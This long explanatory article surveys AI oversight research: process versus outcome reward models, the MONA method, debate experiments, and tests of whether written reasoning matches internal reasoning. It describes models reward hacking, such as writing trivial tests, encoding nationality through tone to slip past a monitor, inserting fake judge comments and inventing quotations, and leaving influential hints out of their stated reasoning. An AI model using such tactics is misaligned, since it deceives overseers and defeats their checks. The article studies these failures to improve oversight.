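For each of 500 test problems, each reward model chose one solution from 1,860. The process reward model's choice was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, with 100 solutions to choose from per question, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

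These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, with labels from the large process reward model instead of humans. The models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every training set size. They did better even when the outcome labels gave no credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning, which suggests that a reward model benefits from learning where a mistake is, not just that there is one.

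These results measure how well a reward model picks out correct answers. Lightman and colleagues chose not to use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so the study can't show whether step rewards would have taught that model to reason better or to write steps that the reward model scores highly. They argue that process supervision has safety advantages because it is easier to interpret and directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. But they graded the selected solutions only on their final answers.

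### Why reasoning models learned from outcomes

Despite these results, the reasoning models that appeared from 2025 on learned mostly from feedback on final answers. In its January 2025 report on R1, an openly released reasoning model, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Its researchers found it hard to define a single step outside neat derivations. They also struggled to judge whether a step was correct, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels could not be produced at the necessary scale. Using a learned scorer also encouraged reward hacking, and retraining the scorer took extra computing power and complicated the training process. DeepSeek still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested.

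Automatic labels can be unreliable because developers usually derive them from final answers. Math-Shepherd, for example, has a model finish a partial solution several times and scores the latest step by how often the final answer is right. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step gets 0.75. But a model can recover from a wrong step or reach an answer it has memorised, so a high score doesn't mean the step is correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic labels can still be less reliable than judgements by people or language models, though filtering for agreement helps. Because the scores depend on final answers, they are also a form of outcome feedback, distributed over the steps.

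In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) combined a process reward model's step scores into one number per solution and trained a model directly on it. The model learned to exploit the scorer, so its scores rose while its share of correct answers stayed flat. The scores matched correctness reasonably well on a standard set of problems but much less well on harder ones, where a model most needs help and where many correct solutions got low scores.

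A program that compares final answers avoids most of this. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a process reward model brings back the kind of opaque scorer, open to gaming by models, that answer checking had removed.

### Step-level rewards in 2026

However, answer checking can fail to provide a training signal, and much of the recent work uses step scores to supply one. Many reasoning models train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. If every answer is wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the comparison. With eight attempts and a 2% chance of success on each, this happens 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues found that a small model with 1.5 billion weights failed every attempt on 45.6% of the standard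 problems and 82.9% of the harder ones.

Their method, VeriGate, uses the process reward model only in those cases. When some answers are right and others are wrong, it uses only the answer check. Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy across six benchmarks rose by about 20% for the small model and 12% for one with 7 billion weights.

VeriGate credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, then compares these totals across the sampled solutions. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a trick that adds the same amount to every total therefore gives no advantage. The proof doesn't cover a trick that adds the same amount to every step's score. An extra 0.1 per step would add 1.0 to the first step's total in a ten-step solution but only 0.5 in a five-step one, which would favor longer solutions.

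A model can also learn to check steps without being trained on step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 4 billion weights finished solutions and had it reason in writing, label each step and predict whether the solution was correct overall. They rewarded only the overall prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions, the model's score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, rose from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 without special training, and a model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5, though it started from a different base model.

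Fan and colleagues also give a formula for when this should work. The model's written thoughts must contain at least

H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

bits of information about which steps are correct. The first term is how uncertain the overall verdict D remains given R, what the network represents before it starts writing. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to its error rate, Pₑ. The third is how uncertain the verdict would remain even if one also knew Y, the correctness of every step. With made-up values of 0.9 bits for the first term, an error rate of 5% and 0.1 bits for the third, the thoughts must contain at least 0.9 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.51 bits. If the third term were 0.7, the result would be negative and the formula would guarantee nothing.

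That is likely with an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, because it can take a poor action and still succeed. The gains were smaller for agents. The 4-billion-weight model's accuracy at finding an agent's first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%, and a larger model got worse on one of the four agent benchmarks.

Most other work also stays close to mathematics. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to train a checker that reads proofs in ordinary language. It presents these labels as cheaper to scale than expert labels and better grounded than labels from a model. *PRO-Step* (2026) moves to questions that require searching through documents. A checker must then decide whether each step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it, and Lean can't check the second.

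Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better reasoning. In a small experiment reported in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with half a billion weights on grade-school problems, rewarding either the final answer or the share of its steps that matched calculations in a reference solution. The model answered 63.7% of problems correctly when trained with step rewards and 53.8% when trained with outcome rewards. But on a sample of 45 problems, about 10 of the step-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with about 18 for the outcome-trained model and 25 before any training.

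These numbers contradict the abstract's claim that step rewards improved the validity of the reasoning. The step-trained model's solutions were also much too long and often contradicted themselves. Matching calculations earned reward wherever they appeared, so training did little to encourage the model to connect them properly. A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% outcome reward did better, with about 27 well-formed solutions and 61.1% accuracy. With 45 problems and one small model, the exact ranking means little, but the result is a reason not to treat accuracy as a measure of sound reasoning.

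### Rewarding each step on its own

Google DeepMind tested the safety claim more directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that receives a score for every step still learns to maximise the total, so it may take a harmless-looking step to help it score well on a later one. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking when the model needs at least two steps to obtain the reward.

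Their remedy is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Let sᵢ be the situation at step i and aᵢ what the model does there. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses aᵢ to maximise

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

where r is the reward for a step, E[…] is an average over what might happen next, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA removes everything after the first term and adds the overseer's approval:

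rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. Rewards from later steps don't count toward earlier ones. The model can still learn long plans, but only plans in which each step looks useful to the overseer. This is close to the version of process supervision that Byrnes criticised, in which no reward depends on what happens after the model acts.

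In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The tests' score counted a tenth as much as the program's.

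The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and ran each method ten times. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, they told it that it was a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve. They acknowledge that this probably affected what the model learned in subtle ways.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated consistently. When asked to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, and it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. On the same task, the model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function.

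Both methods used the same scores but led to different behaviour. For example, say a program passes seven of ten thorough tests but all ten trivial ones, and either set of tests would get full marks of 0.1. Ignoring the length penalty, ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the thorough tests with 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and the trivial ones with 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, so trivial tests become more common. Under MONA, the tests earn 0.1 either way, which removes the reason to cheat even if the overseer doesn't notice the cheating.

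### What MONA costs

The MONA model earned less measured reward during training than the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but its programs did better on thorough tests that neither model had seen. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA will almost inevitably earn less, since ordinary reinforcement learning maximises total reward and MONA does not. This is a loss only when the extra reward would come from better performance. In this experiment, much of it came from cheating. In Go, where the score can't be faked, it would come from better play, and the researchers think MONA would be unlikely to find a move like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder.

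Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible behaviour, and so loses no performance, if the approval reflects perfect knowledge of how the best strategy would turn out. If the approval reflects how an expert would carry on, MONA does at least as well as the expert. No overseer has perfect foresight, however. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking in those systems.

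MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit inside one step. The programming model could have written a program that listed the expected output for each test. The overseer must catch such tricks herself, so the steps have to be small enough for her to judge. A model can also still make a step look better to her than it is.

MONA also needs a source of approval. In a toy world, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole, but it can earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the original data that agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time, while those trained using MONA with perfect approval did not cheat and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

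Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned overseer. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million originally, so the agent may not have learned enough to do the task or to cheat. The lack of cheating is therefore only weak evidence that training with a learned overseer is safe.

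One test in the original paper avoids this difficulty by starting with an agent that always cheated. After training with MONA, the agent had unlearned the cheating and learned the intended behaviour, so MONA did more than keep it from discovering the trick.

### A clean summary and a biased decision

The same study has the clearest example of a step that a monitor approves even though it serves a purpose the monitor would reject. Gemini had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the summary alone. A monitor read the whole summary and penalised any hint of nationality.

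Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The model received +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so without using nationality it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it averaged more than 0.4, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1.

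The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When the researchers labelled her Welsh, the summary described her debts as very low relative to her income. When they changed only that word to "English", the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities throughout the data sharply reduced the model's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

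The monitor may not have caused the model to convey the information through tone instead of mentioning nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training began.

MONA's protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In another version of the experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the researchers used the score for that decision as approval. The summaries began to reveal nationality again. The automatic step labels described earlier raise the same problem, because they also come from letting a model finish the work. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude such labels from MONA. A developer who wants accuracy may reasonably use them, and may also pass credit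 back from later steps as VeriGate does, but both choices reintroduce the incentive MONA is meant to remove.

A scorer that read only the summaries would have given the biased model nearly full marks. The researchers found the bias because they knew which fact to change. In this case the text did carry a little information about the bias, but in other cases it might carry none. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that written steps do not necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which may take place in its activations.

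Suppose two models simplify 16/64 to 1/4. One finds the answer by dividing the top and bottom by 16, while the other recalls the answer and then writes down the same division. Any method that scores only the written steps must give both models the same reward, and a proof checker such as Lean could confirm only that the division is valid. To tell the models apart, an overseer would have to alter the written division and see whether the answer changed, or look in the activations for evidence of how each model reached its answer.

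## Debate experiments with human and model judges

Debate relies on an opponent to point out doubtful steps, and since 2018 researchers have been measuring how much this helps. They usually pick a question whose answer they know and give the debaters an advantage over the judge, such as a text that only the debaters can read. One debater argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and the researchers count how often the judge decides correctly.

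That count means little without a baseline, such as the judge's accuracy with no help. Another baseline is consultancy, in which a single model or person argues for an answer with no opponent. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. Consultancy represents ordinary training on human approval, where nobody contests the model's case for its own answer.

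### When debaters know something the judge doesn't

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, according to Quanta Magazine, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small network trained to name a digit from six of its lit pixels, chosen at random. Alone, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players who could see the whole picture each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and then took turns revealing pixels. When they revealed six pixels, the judge sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

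Part of this improvement came from the rules, because the players narrowed the judge's choice from ten digits to two. In a harder version, where the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one, the judge was right 74.4% of the time with six pixels. Most of the lies that still worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only lit pixels, so when the digit was a 5, the honest player couldn't show the judge a dark pixel that would have been lit in an 8.

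Experiments with language began badly. In two papers from 2022, Parrish and colleagues reported that people who hadn't read the whole of a story answered hard questions about it no more accurately after seeing one or two rounds of arguments for each answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result from longer debates in which the judge could ask questions. They recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team. The debaters read a science-fiction story, and the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. She could stop whenever she liked, and her score was

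log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she gave the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. Moving from 80% to 90% confidence in the correct answer raised the first term from −0.32 to −0.15, which was worth about three more rounds. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive well enough for an opponent to make a difference. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with stories of the same kind. Debates between models raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more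 persuasive, as debate's supporters had hoped.

### When the judge can see everything

If the judge can't read the story, a debater can help her just by quoting the right sentence. Quoting doesn't help an overseer who can see everything but can't work out what follows from it, like the person judging AlphaGo's move.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate without hidden information in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using tasks such as mathematics, programming and logic. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks than on tasks with hidden information, and it did not consistently beat a judge that answered alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Debate may therefore work best when the debaters are only somewhat stronger than the judge.

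In *Scaling laws for scalable oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how oversight changes as that gap widens. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for each one lost. They then calculated how often a chain of models, each overseeing a stronger one, would succeed in overseeing the last. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated a success rate of about 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other games, one of which involved finding flaws hidden in code. All the rates fell as the overseen system became stronger. The figures come from fitting curves to game results and extending them, so the ranking is probably more trustworthy than the percentages.

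*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why debate helps some judges and not others. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and a second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether it agreed with that solution. Both then argued their positions to a weaker judge that could see the problem and the solution. In consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer.

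They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. For each kind,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and R is the share of such solutions that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate. But its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

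They also reviewed the judges' written verdicts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution for itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
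| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic had essentially no such advantage. Unlike the other judges, the judges in those two pairs also often summarised what each side had said instead of checking the critic's objection. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, it is unclear which one matters more, and five pairs is a small sample.

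Almost all the gain came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairs, removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of the judge's verdicts unchanged. The first message gave the critic's verdict and a specific reason for it, such as an input that would make the program fail. Once the judge had checked that reason, further argument seldom changed its verdict. The judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A second consultant didn't close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit didn't come merely from giving the judge more to read.

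In those three pairs, the judge approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This would be useful in training, where rewarding bad work does more harm than failing to reward good work.

However, this was a mild form of debate. The critic could agree with the proposer, both could win, and neither had been trained to persuade this judge. The critic had little reason to hide its opinion, so its first message probably gave the judge much of the information that a reliable reading of its beliefs would have. The tasks also needed dependable answers. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same team describes abandoning several data sets because the supposedly correct answers were often wrong, and others because models already solved nearly everything in them.

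### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and model judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of claims about unfamiliar science and technology. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or had only supported exploratory research. The judges chose a claim before reading the debate and again afterwards. The researchers balanced the human groups so that about half the people in each began with a false belief about the general topic.

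Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The two groups started ten points apart, which makes their gains harder to compare, and people who read debates still finished only a little above chance. But their confidence was informative, since those who reported at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further.

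The results for models were more mixed than the title suggests. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could have been due to chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 was still far more accurate after debate than the people whom debate had helped.

Carro and colleagues think this is because the larger models already knew most of the facts and had little left to learn. The judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues had much more to learn, since they couldn't know what happened in stories they hadn't read. To study judges that start out wrong, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold false beliefs about the topic. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy under these instructions fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the models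 were also told both to answer from their assigned perspective and to change their minds if they met strong reasons, so a model that kept its false belief may simply have been answering from its assigned perspective.

Discussion sometimes made panels of models less accurate. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus, it lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Members in the minority often gave in to the majority whether or not they were right. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but the researchers had also given those judges different personal backgrounds, which may have contributed.

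People have weaknesses of their own. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about four detective stories. Both sides had the same evidence. In most of the debates, one side also used a rhetorical technique that appeals to a known bias, such as writing at greater length or using technical language. The researchers gave the technique sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. They measured its effect as

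½ × [P(A wins when A uses it) − P(A wins when B uses it)].

Liu and colleagues found that the rhetorical techniques had an average effect of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. An effect of that size would mean, for example, that side A won 58.6% of debates when it used the technique and 41.4% when its opponent did. The estimates for the four techniques were similar, but there were too few judges to establish an effect for any one of them. The researchers also kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges, which made them more likely to find an effect. The experiment shows that an opponent's replies don't fully protect people from rhetoric, but it can't show how often debaters would learn such rhetoric for themselves.

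Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference may just mean that the two stories where it spoke first were easier. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with a model judge, which favoured the second speaker. That speaker had an obvious advantage, because nobody could answer its last speech.

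Noticing a rhetorical technique may help judges resist it. Those who correctly identified the side using one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified the side after giving their verdict, and someone who has just decided against a debater may be quicker to call that debater biased. Judges who explained their decision by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges. Asking judges to look for such evidence might help, though nobody has tested this.

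### When debaters learn from the judge's verdicts

The debaters in most of these experiments were people or prompted models, which had no chance to learn over thousands of debates what misleads the judge. Training a model to debate gives it that chance. It also changes what counts as success, because developers want a model that gives better answers and may not care whether the judge gets better at deciding debates.

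One approach is to strengthen the judge first. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes training a judge against a fixed set of debaters on questions with known answers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael also trained their judge, so that its stated probabilities would match how often it was right (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, Julian Michael said that an earlier model judge had judged consultants correct about 90% of the time. If the consultant is right half the time, such a judge can't be more than 60% accurate, which makes debate look good by comparison. With the better judge, Arnesen and colleagues still found that accuracy rose as debaters got better at winning, but found no such improvement in consultancy.

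A Google DeepMind team ran a harder test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward). The team trained one model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A smaller judge, kept fixed during training, gave eight verdicts on each debate. If six favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In the comparison condition, Alice faced the judge without Bob. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

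When only Alice and the judge took part, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments written as if the judge had made them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Alice's reward kept rising, while the accuracy of her answers peaked and then fell.

With Bob in the game, Alice did not develop these tricks. The judge's verdicts stayed about as closely correlated with the truth as they were early in training, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak without Bob was 72.6%, and a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45%, or (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), of the accuracy that developers lose by relying on the judge. The stability matters more than the two extra points because developers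 who don't have the answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

Bob behaved less well. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded for making Alice lose, and by late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. In early runs with no length limit on his criticism, he won almost every debate by writing at great length, and the researchers report that accuracy collapsed. They had to limit him to 150 words, which may also prevent him from explaining a subtle error.

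The team tolerates some of this because, as in the original proposal, only the opening answer matters after training. Bob may lie, as long as his attacks teach Alice to give correct answers that survive them. This aim is narrower than having two honest debaters, so Alice's answers can become more accurate without the debate becoming more honest. In a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, which the paper cites, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. That solver could already handle most of its problems at the start, whereas Google DeepMind's still had much to learn.

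The value of longer debates also seems to depend on training and on the judge. Elasky and colleagues used untrained debaters and found that rebuttals made no difference. Google DeepMind also found no advantage to rebuttals with its standard judge. But when the team stopped the judge from reasoning at length, letting Alice reply to Bob greatly improved her accuracy, almost to the level she reached with the standard judge and no reply.

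Findings also differ on whether the critic has to learn. According to the Google DeepMind paper, Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic improved accuracy but that optimising the critic added little. They optimised it by selecting the best of several sampled arguments instead of training the model. In Google DeepMind's preliminary training runs, a fixed critic was no better than no critic. Perhaps a fixed critic is good enough until the solver has trained enough to find the critic's blind spots.

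### Errors that knowing a debater's beliefs would prevent

In the experiments with hidden stories, a judge who could reliably tell which answer each debater believed would hardly need the debate. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the judges' errors in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in 33% the judge had stopped too soon. In consultancy, 52% of errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Most of these debaters and consultants presumably knew the right answer, since careful readers of the stories had agreed on it. A judge who knew what they believed could have avoided the error even when they argued badly or hid the evidence.

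Human judges reached 57.6% accuracy after reading debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They would probably have done better by adopting Opus's opinion instead of weighing its arguments. Five other commercial models picked the correct claim between 85% and 93% of the time before any debate, and if Opus knew the facts equally well, the improvement would have been large. But these experiments make knowledge of a model's beliefs look especially valuable, because the researchers chose questions that the debaters could answer.

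A debater's beliefs are hard to infer from its arguments. Carro and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 moral or contested questions and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same when the question was reworded. In debates on those questions, models won more often when they argued for the view they had expressed earlier. But when another model compared a debater's arguments for and against the debater's own view, it rated the arguments against that view as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. A judge who looked for the better-written case could therefore favour the side its author disbelieved. When the models could choose a side, they also tended to pick the one that matched the judge's supposed opinions rather than their own.

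In a separate experiment, Google DeepMind found that a model could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but struggled to convince the judge. The model, Bob, learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately when the team rewarded it for doing so, but made only slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. Direct evidence of Bob's assessment could help, provided that the judge gave it more weight than Bob's arguments.

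A judge might have that evidence and not use it. The two unsuccessful judges in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues could see whether the critic agreed with the solution, and one of them stopped checking most solutions for itself once a critic was present. Rhetoric would also still work when both debaters sincerely believed their own case, because the judge couldn't tell from their sincerity which of them was right. On a moral question, both might be sincere and there might be no agreed answer to check against.

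It also would not help when the debaters are wrong. In the three pairs where debate worked, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic, and the critic's errors were mostly approvals of incorrect solutions. These were probably honest mistakes, because the critic had no incentive to approve a solution it could tell was wrong.

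## Experiments on whether written reasoning matches internal reasoning

An overseer who rewards a step usually hopes to strengthen the reasoning behind it, and a judge may assume a debater's stated reasons are its real ones. Both the overseer and the judge are mistaken if the model reached its answer some other way. Researchers test for this by changing what the model reads or writes and checking whether its answer changes, and by tracing the computation inside the network. The results depend heavily on how hard the task is for the model.

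### Planting a hint

One test is to give a model a hint and check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added misleading hints to questions, for example by attributing a particular answer to an expert. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the hints regularly changed the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. For example, a model might answer B to a question, but D when the question also mentions that a professor favours D. If the model then defends D purely on the facts, it has left out what changed its answer.

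Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this test to models trained to reason at length. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, so an overseer who read their reasoning would have missed nearly all of this reward hacking.

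Young repeated the test on 12 openly released models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

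These percentages depend on the wording of the hints and on the judge. Young's figure for R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge had a broader definition of acknowledgement. When the same switches were classified by a combination of keyword searches and a panel of three models, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. It is safer to conclude that models often leave out a decisive influence than to rely on any one rate.

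How often an overseer would see the hint mentioned also depends on which text they read. In a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the hint in their preliminary reasoning about 87.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% in their final responses. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suspects that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short response to a multiple-choice question may have no room for it.

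### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses omitting an influence with misreporting the rest of the reasoning. Text is a compressed account of a computation spread across a whole network, so it will always leave something out. In their own hint test, three small models failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. But when the researchers replaced some of the reasoning the test counted as unfaithful with an ellipsis, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint, so that reasoning had evidently affected the answer.

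They also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. If c of n sampled responses mention it, this chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For a hint from a professor, one model's chance came close to 90% with 16 responses. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is just incompleteness. However, a model that mentioned the hint in only one response in ten would reach about 81% with 16 tries, and an overseer usually reads one response. For hints in the question's formatting, extra responses made little difference.

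Their other finding is more worrying for someone who scores steps. Reasoning that never mentioned the hint could still carry part of its influence, because the hint changed what the model wrote and that text then affected the answer. The loan summaries in Google DeepMind's experiment similarly conveyed nationality through tone.

A model's written reasoning can also be unfaithful when the prompt contains no planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments probably justified an answer the model was already inclined to give. Models trained to reason at length contradicted themselves less often, but still did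 so sometimes.

### Changing a step

Another approach is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion weights. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's working. The model continued from there and got 6%, which wasn't among the options. It then picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so it was clearly using the written working.

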